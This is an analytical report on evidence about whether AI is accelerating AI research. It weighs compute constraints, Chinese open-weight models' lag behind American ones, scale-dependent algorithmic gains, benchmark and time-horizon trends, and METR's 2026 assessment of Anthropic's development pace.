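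A sudden rise in customer demand could supply evidence without anyone designing a study. If serving users took 15 units of compute away from experiments in the example, experiment compute would fall by 25%. Software research would become about 12% slower with an exponent of 0.45, 25% slower if compute were the only constraint, and hardly slower if researchers could compensate by planning better. Current measures of software progress are too rough to detect a 12% change over a few months, but a company could check its own records to see which projects its researchers dropped and whether they reached the same results with smaller experiments.

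## Progress by researchers with little compute

Chinese AI companies have far fewer chips than their American rivals, so comparing the two is a kind of natural experiment. If the Chinese companies keep up by doing better research, then labor can replace compute. In the January 2026 list on LessWrong, such progress is strong evidence against a compute bottleneck. But the Chinese companies may also keep up by borrowing from the American companies, and then the comparison is only weak evidence about σ.

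### A few months behind on a fraction of the compute

Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish many of their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier.

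Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average on its Capabilities Index since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch in October, reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American companies six to nine months ahead overall.

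The gap in compute is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses counts of cooling units in satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. The chips running there equal about 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one.

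Neither comparison shows how much compute Moonshot has. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts a leading American company's compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 times. Chinese companies have also used smuggled chips and rented others in neighboring countries (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), so official counts of chips in China are too low.

OpenAI's compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year, so the 3.5-fold difference is roughly one year of growth at that rate. Suppose two companies differ by that much in compute but have equally good staff, grow at that same rate and learn nothing from each other. If only compute mattered, the models of the company with less compute would be about a year behind.

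Now suppose labor alone drives software progress. The two companies then have equally good software, but the poorer one trains its models with 3.5 times less compute. If software efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year, and the poorer company needs about six months to make up the difference. Anson Ho of Epoch AI now guesses that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, though he would not be surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, the poorer company needs about four months.

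Even the most favorable assumption about labor therefore can't explain a gap of only two or three months, unless the Chinese companies have better researchers. If they don't, either they are getting help from the leaders or the real gap is larger than the measured one. Gaps of six months or more can be explained without such help, but they are consistent with a wide range of views about how much compute matters.

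Amazon is another reason to doubt that the gap mainly reflects compute. It runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, yet Raschka found that its open-weight model Ergo lagged by 177 days, nearly twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Other reasons the gap could be small

Followers can copy ideas from what the leaders publish, and a successful product shows that an approach works even if its maker keeps the details secret. DeepSeek came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Ho doesn't find this very mysterious, because software was improving quickly and DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of other models.

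Catching up with little compute is weaker evidence that labor can replace compute than leading would be. Suppose a leader has to test twenty ideas to find one that works, and a follower hears which one it was. The follower needs only a twentieth of the experiments, even if σ is zero and extra thinking cannot replace any of them. AI researchers in an intelligence explosion would be in the leader's position, with nobody to tell them which idea to test. Stronger evidence would be a group with few chips finding important methods first, and the leaders then adopting them.

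Moonshot says it has made such discoveries. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a company representative credited the gains of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to original design work, including a new optimizer and a form of attention (the mechanism that lets a model relate the words in a text to each other) that needs less compute. 佘 reports this as a reply to the common charge that Chinese progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

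Distillation can save a lot of compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of the compute. But researchers can save compute this way only if someone else has already trained the larger model.

佘 argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the charge, because Moonshot released it after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. The timing is some evidence, but Moonshot could still have used outputs it collected earlier. A company can also both distill a rival's model and invent a better optimizer.

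The next year may be more informative. Parekh reports that in November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and model outputs at the same time. If the gap stays at three or four months, distillation was probably less important than its critics believe. If it widens, the cause will be hard to identify, since the Chinese companies will have lost compute as well as training data.

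The leaders may also be further ahead than their products suggest because, as Raschka notes, they could have reached the same scores earlier with private models. K3.1 Pro matches Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had an equally good model two months before it released Fable 5.1, the gap in research would be five months instead of three. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on October 23, 12 days before it released the weights, so measuring to the release of the weights slightly overstates the gap.

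Benchmark scores can mislead too, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on the public ones but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. This difference is as large as Epoch's average gap.

### Whether small experiments hold at large scale

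Even without these complications, a 3.5-fold shortage would be a poor test of σ. In Davidson's formula, a company with that shortage and a full staff makes software progress at about 50% of the normal speed if σ is 0.71, as in manufacturing, and at 53% if σ is 1, a difference too small to measure. With a hundredth of the compute, the speeds are 4% and 10%. Groups with very few chips, such as university labs, are therefore more informative than Chinese companies, provided their discoveries in small experiments also work in large training runs.

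The transformer is one discovery that carried over from small models to large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared it with the LSTM, the design that language models commonly used before 2017. None of the models tested had more than 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Researchers with a few chips could therefore have identified the better design, but they would have greatly underestimated how much better it was.

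Gundlach and colleagues also compared two optimizers. Adam had an advantage of less than twofold over the older method, SGD, and this stayed about the same as the models grew. An improvement like this is ideal for researchers with little compute, because they can measure its benefit at every size by testing one small model. But Gundlach and colleagues tested Adam only on small models, so it is weaker evidence than the transformer, which every leading company has since used at very large scale.

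Other small experiments have given the wrong answer. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues proposed a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. The rule recommended too little data, partly because their models were small. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules work about equally well in small training runs but not in large ones, so someone with a small budget would have had little reason to notice the mistake. Ho also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

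Small tests are also misleading when researchers combine their results. Gundlach and colleagues measured a series of improvements one at a time, and multiplying the gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute. When the improvements were applied together, the reduction was only 7.9-fold.

Their paper is a revised version of the retraining study behind Tadepalli's lowest growth figure, and it now accounts for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The switch to the transformer and the move to Chinchilla scaling make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both improve efficiency more in larger training runs. In small training runs, the total gain over those years is less than 100-fold.

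The large figure is extrapolated to training runs more than 100,000 times the size of the largest LSTM experiments, so it could be far off. The study also leaves out training after the initial phase and includes no experiments on better data, which Ho believes drove much of the recent progress. It does show fairly well that the value of some improvements, including the most important one, depends on scale.

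### Scale-dependent methods with a fixed stock of chips

If most software progress comes from methods that help more at larger scale, then some of the progress attributed to new ideas comes from older ideas working better as companies buy more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would mostly disappear.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of the effect from an earlier version of the Gundlach study. Training efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, as the compute used in training runs grew. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that progress would have come from the transformer.

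Slowing software growth by that much would cut any estimate of r almost in half. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 1, and a shortage of experiment compute could reduce it further.

Scale dependence also worsens that shortage, because AI researchers would need near-frontier experiments to find such methods, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ to be close to zero when they counted those experiments instead of raw compute.

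A company could partly get around the limit by giving up experiments. Final training runs use only a small part of R&D compute, so the company could make its largest run several times bigger on the same chips. It could do this only once, however, and it would have less compute left for finding new methods.

Forethought also makes the opposite argument. If each scale of training has its own pool of useful methods, past progress is a poor guide to how many can be found at scales that companies have only just reached, and there could be far more than before. An explosion that began after training runs had grown from 10^27 to 10^32 operations could draw on methods that do not work at all today. Such methods might also be easier to find, because a large improvement is noticeable even when researchers implement it badly. On this view, the size of training runs when the chip supply stops growing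 matters as much as the number of AI researchers.

The first argument has more evidence because it rests on measurements of past methods, while the second is about methods nobody has seen. But the measurements cover only the initial phase of training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a weak model has few successes to learn from, but knows of no conclusive evidence for this. If recent progress has come mainly from better data and practice tasks, AI researchers might be able to keep producing those without larger training runs.

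### How each side reads the record

Proponents can point out that the gap has not widened. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, while K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions, even Lambert was surprised that the leaders' extra compute had not given them a growing advantage.

Proponents still think compute matters. Parrack, writing for Forethought, estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls compute bottlenecks "very plausible" and accepts that progress might be much slower if it depends on methods that emerge only at new scales.

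Skeptics focus on how the followers keep up. In Interconnects, Lambert describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. He also considers closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores. The skeptics' argument about scale-dependent methods is stronger, because dependence on scale would limit the leaders as well as the followers.

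Ho came to think an intelligence explosion was less likely after studying researchers with little compute. He still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce 100,000-fold software progress in a year, which is within Davidson's range for nearly the same outcome.

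## Trends in the abilities and efficiency of released models

If AI is speeding up AI research, released models should eventually improve at a faster rate than before. Outsiders can look for this because they can test released models without seeing a company's budget or work records. They have to distinguish a real change of pace from noise, and then work out what caused it.

### Detecting a change of pace

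A curve that can bend will always fit past scores at least as closely as a straight line, so a close fit proves little. Researchers test the two more fairly by fitting each to the scores of models released before a certain date and measuring how far off its predictions are for later models. They then move the date forward and repeat.

Epoch AI ran this test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. For the ECI, the first round used only models released by June 2024. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months.

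Epoch found strong evidence that progress on three of the four measures had sped up rather than followed a single straight line since 2023. The best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

WeirdML was the exception: a single straight line predicted its scores best. This may be because companies did not train their models for such tight limits. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and math, where a program can check the answers. Companies can use reinforcement learning most easily on such tasks, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

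The shape of the acceleration matters as much as its existence, because a strengthening feedback loop should produce a curve that keeps bending upward, while two straight lines describe one break followed by steady progress. Epoch AI could not clearly tell which pattern was right, since several of the bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The two-line version also benefited from hindsight, as Epoch already knew that reasoning models had been important. Even the label "reasoning" covers several changes. Within a few months, companies had begun using more compute to answer each question, doing more reinforcement learning, and having models write out their reasoning.

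### The Capabilities Index in late 2026

In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch's November 11 newsletter listed Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, and Hong reported days later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

In September, Epoch calculated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it should have risen about two points in the eight weeks before Fable 5.2's release, but it rose five. The November newsletter lists GPT-6 Astra at 169 instead of 166, probably because Epoch estimates all scores together and they shift as results come in. That three-point revision equals about two and a half months of progress at the September rate, so the five-point gain is notable but far from proof of a new trend.

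The total also depends on which abilities the index includes. In Epoch AI's September figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on math but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. Fable 5.1 would have ranked first on an index with more coding benchmarks.

### Time horizons of a working week

Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and estimates of their doubling time have shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. After METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth of about tenfold a year, or one doubling about every 110 days.

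Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next major update in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). On these figures, growth sped up through 2024 and 2025 but did not speed up further in 2026. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

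The doubling time applies to work that a program can check. METR also added tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

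### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To find a model's horizon, METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A precise estimate requires many tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, but the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

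Models then became too capable for the tasks to measure precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 110 days, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

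Longer tasks help with this, but few experts are available to spend a week on a test task, so the human times in the November update are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much errors in human times matter. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers every model's horizon by the same factor.

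An error in the recorded human times that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than they appear to.

The same proportional increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon can rise quickly through the easier range with little real improvement, while steady doubling after that requires larger gains.

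Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. Whether progress is accelerating can therefore depend on the choice of scale. For example, time horizons that double at a steady rate form a straight line on a logarithmic scale but a steep upward curve when plotted in hours. Acceleration on several measures built in different ways is better evidence than acceleration on one, though the measures in Epoch's study overlap in subject matter.

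### Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two months after Opus 4.6. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the model represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. That would be three times the usual pace.

On Epoch's index, however, outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161, close to the existing trend. A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that this figure was just a conversion of Anthropic's own scores. The result looks like a large jump from earlier Anthropic models, but not when OpenAI's and Google's models are included. Anthropic had been behind on the index, so part of the jump may have been Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

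More training compute could explain the rest. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much, so Todd infers that it may have been about five times as large. A smaller increase might have been enough. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, it triples in six months and grows by a factor of 1.44 in two months. About twice the usual training compute would make up the difference. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, Anthropic would need about three times the usual amount.

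A model's price is weak evidence of its size, though. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps in ability.

AI help with research can account for much less. Anthropic's staff said that Opus 4.6 had made them about twice as productive. Even if that is accurate, Greenblatt's formula implies that AI progress became only about 1.3 times as fast. Tripling the pace of AI progress would take a serial labor acceleration of about 12, far above the fourfold gain that staff later reported for Mythos Preview.

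Another possibility is that models are learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors. If so, a model that can manage a project lasting weeks might soon manage one lasting months. The commenter doubted this, because a junior programmer who can complete tasks that take several weeks cannot automatically lead a large project for years. Todd thinks the most plausible explanation is a fluke or a one-time increase in compute, but does not rule out the others.

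These explanations imply different trends in later models. An unusually large training run should cause a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old rate. Growing help from AI, or general skills that make each further task easier to learn, should make the trend steeper.

The evidence since April is mixed. The best ECI score in April was 161. At the old rate of 14 points a year, it would have risen to about 167 by mid-September and 169 by early November. The actual best scores were 166 and 174, so progress followed the old rate until September and then exceeded it. As much as three of the five extra points may not be real progress if Epoch's revision of GPT-6 Astra's score reflects a general upward shift. METR judged Mythos 5, released in June, to be roughly on trend.

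The trend in Anthropic's internal index, which METR used in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looks more like a lasting change. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the scores quite well. With so few models, a moderately steeper slope is hard to distinguish from two or three good releases.

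### Benchmark gains and everyday work

Companies can also raise scores by training models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Ability then appears to accelerate, but the models' usefulness to researchers rises more slowly than their scores.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates of time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment by Naam, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The METR-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Faisal reports that, in Naam's figures, the gap had roughly tripled since June.

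The size of the gap between benchmark and everyday time horizons is weak evidence about acceleration. METR times people who are new to a project, who take longer than employees who know it well, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Both differences can make everyday horizons shorter without changing how fast they grow. A widening gap matters more because it means models are improving more slowly at everyday work than on benchmarks.

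Naam lists three objections to his comparison: the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks can greatly shorten a horizon measured at a high success rate. If no model could do 15% of the tasks, for instance because models lacked access to a necessary system, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its measured horizon would be very short even if it handled long tasks well. But impossible tasks would explain a widening gap only if their share were rising, or if benchmark horizons were growing fast while impossible tasks held down the horizons for everyday work.

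Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks the possibility that developers tune models to benchmarks should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

### How fast software efficiency improves

Compute is a more natural scale than benchmark points. Researchers can choose a level of ability and measure how much less training compute a model needs to reach it each year. This rate is the growth of software efficiency, which is closer than benchmark gains to what a software intelligence explosion would have to accelerate.

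The simplest method is to find models of similar ability from different years and draw a line through their training compute. Usually only a handful of such models exist, so the results can be absurd. Epoch AI's Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Continuing at that rate for a year would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or about 244 million.

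The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI models, relating each one's ability to its compute and release date. This uses more data, but it needs assumptions about that relationship. One of Ho's own studies assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

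The table gives the main estimates Ho collected, from two studies he co-wrote, a third by Aaron Scher, and a fourth by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Study | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
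| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgment | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

Ho's guess of tenfold a year includes training after the initial phase, which the studies mostly leave out because companies don't publish how much compute they use for it. To check the general size of the gains, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute and did far better on a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies a twofold to fivefold gain each year.

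Better data may explain much of the improvement. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have grown almost a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Over that period, companies replaced raw web text with carefully filtered and artificial data aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had reached more than $1 billion in revenue by 2025. When Ho and his co-authors used statistics to separate the sources of the gains, most seemed to come from using data more efficiently, but small changes to the method could reverse the result.

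Better training data may not fully explain the very fast progress, because some studies still found it after trying to exclude models trained on other models' outputs. Methods that work better at larger scale are another likely source. But Epoch AI's Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than these methods do.

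Nobody has found a clear break in the software efficiency trend. The higher estimates from 2025 don't show that progress sped up, because the studies used different methods and one still produced an estimate of a threefold gain. Early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the compute to reach a given score on some science and math benchmarks, but that was a one-time gain. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years and is unsure how fast it was before. If the pace doubled from threefold to ninefold a year, both rates would fall within his range of twofold to fiftyfold.

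### Whether acceleration comes from the loop

The clearest acceleration in the public data came too early for AI research assistants to have caused it. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. In METR's trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. Help from AI also takes time to show up in released models, because a company must first finish its experiments and then train and test a model. If coding agents have sped up progress, the effect should appear from about late 2025. Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2 fit that timing, but the break that Epoch found does not.

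Growth in compute is harder to rule out. Experiment compute that grows at a constant rate can support a steady pace of progress, but if it starts growing faster, progress can accelerate without any help from AI. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. The extra revenue paid for more chips. Even assuming Anthropic paid 50% more for short-term capacity, its compute was growing almost fivefold a year just before it released Fable 5.2.

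Companies can also move compute to a more productive kind of training. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, but after that it can't grow much faster than total training compute. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or something else, possibly AI help, had replaced it as a source of growth.

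Evidence that AI caused some acceleration would not show a self-sustaining loop. Narayanan treats automated tasks, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion as separate steps, none of which guarantees the next. He also describes a "production-progress paradox," in which individual scientists produce more while science as a whole advances more slowly. AI could make this worse if researchers all use similar models and so pursue the same ideas.

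In September 2026, Naam argued that the data showed no runaway acceleration, even though AI was already helping to improve AI. He added that companies were using exponentially more resources to maintain the pace of progress and might need better AI just to prevent a slowdown. On this view, steady progress despite rapid growth in both compute and AI help is evidence that the feedback loop is weak.

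Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, called it cogent but said it relied on many assumptions, and he remained undecided. Epoch's April study does not really contradict Naam. It found that progress was faster than in 2023, but a single speed-up followed by steady progress described the data best. The November ECI scores are a more direct challenge to his argument because they came out after his essay and were above the trend. They came from two companies, so a fluke at one of them is a less likely explanation, but both companies were also buying far more compute.

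Proponents can also answer that the loop should be weak while people still do much of the research. Greenblatt guessed in April that AI made Anthropic's labor 1.55 times as productive, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. The ECI would then rise by about 17 points a year instead of 14. After a full year, that difference would be no larger than Epoch's revision of GPT-6 Astra's score, so steady progress until September is compatible with a modest speedup from AI.

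This trend is harder to reconcile with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. By the same formula, that gain would raise the pace to about 25 points a year, or roughly ten points between April and September, but the best score rose by about five. The delay before research reaches a released model could explain some of the difference, as could stronger models that companies didn't release.

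## METR's inspection of Anthropic in 2026

Benchmark scores can show that models are improving faster, but outsiders have to guess how much compute went into each model and what a company has built but not released. In 2026 METR examined both at Anthropic, using the company's own records. METR reported on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI had caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication.

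### Access, data and redactions

The inspection ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's staff put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received. The list included measures of pretraining (the initial phase of training) and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI sped up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw data on headcount and AI use, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) mentions employee surveys too.

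METR worked only from records and conversations. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Even so, METR received more access than it expected.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free AI access, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

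METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended heavily on it. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster.

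Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had earlier assessed another part of the company's August risk report for METR under very different terms. Anthropic could have vetoed that review altogether, but it redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, so they had little confidential information to reveal. The November team saw much more and could publish a smaller share of it.

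### How METR fitted the trend

Most of the public evidence for a faster pace comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the models' scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the day most employees got access as its date.

Several figures came out of the assessment, and they answer different questions.

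| Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of AECI scores in METR's main analysis |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Growth of AECI scores under alternative assumptions |
| 1.4 times | Growth when METR includes models from all developers |
| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | METR's overall judgment, including evidence it could not publish |

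dprkay reads the newer trend on METR's chart as rising about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier trend at about 15 points a year. Anthropic's models therefore gained roughly as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate.

The internal models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump at Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card of one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9.

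But the internal models may not all be separate observations of Anthropic's progress. Two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay infers that each is a version of the same pretrained model as its public counterpart. If so, a lucky pretraining run would raise the scores of both models in a pair.

The 1.5 to 2.8 interval accounts for error in each model's score, Brinsa explains, but not for the choice of models. It also relies on the statistical assumptions used to turn benchmark results into a score.

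To place models on a single scale, METR has to make an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and this one has a large effect. Suppose, for simplicity, that each model solves every task below a certain difficulty and fails the rest. One model solves 50% of a benchmark, its successor solves 80% a year later, and a third model solves 95% a year after that. If the tasks are spread evenly across difficulty levels, the second gain in ability is half the first. If their difficulty follows a bell curve, the two gains are nearly equal. With a long enough tail of very hard tasks, the second gain is several times as large as the first.

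The same test results can therefore indicate a slowdown, steady progress or a sharp acceleration. When METR changed the assumed distribution, its estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The problem gets worse as models approach perfect scores, as they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks, because the result then depends on a few very hard tasks.

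METR gives two possible explanations for the 1.4-fold figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise only corrects that error, and 1.9 is probably too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores exaggerate what their models can do, and including them could make Anthropic's acceleration look too small. Because these explanations imply opposite corrections, 1.4 can't simply replace 1.9.

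The series is also short, with 19 months before the break and about 12 after it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives several reasons the true acceleration might be lower, including an unusually slow historical rate. If Anthropic's models would normally have gained 20 points a year instead of 15, a pace of 29 points would be an acceleration of only 1.45 times.

### METR's overall judgment

METR's figure of about 2 is a judgment based on everything it saw, including internal measures it couldn't describe, and not just its AECI estimate of 1.9 rounded up. Most, but not all, of the team agreed on the figure of about 2.

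METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's pace of progress is compatible with both a modest boost and a dramatic one. A pace of 1.3 would mean that Anthropic made about 16 months of ordinary progress in a year, and a pace of 3 would mean that it made three years' worth. The range isn't a confidence interval, because METR did not calculate it from data or attach a probability to it.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which a program can usually check, and METR calls the connection to broader abilities uncertain. The research judgment that skeptics consider hardest to automate could be improving much more slowly.

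### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, was not the cause. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and could look for a change directly, whereas Todd had to guess from the price of Mythos Preview how much larger the model was.

This is the strongest causal finding in the assessment because it relies on records rather than on impressions of how useful AI is. But it doesn't rule out experiment compute as a cause. Anthropic's total spending on compute was rising quickly, so researchers may have had far more chips to test ideas on even if final training runs grew at their usual rate.

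METR then guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Brinsa calls this a subjective estimate and notes that METR was substantially uncertain about it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

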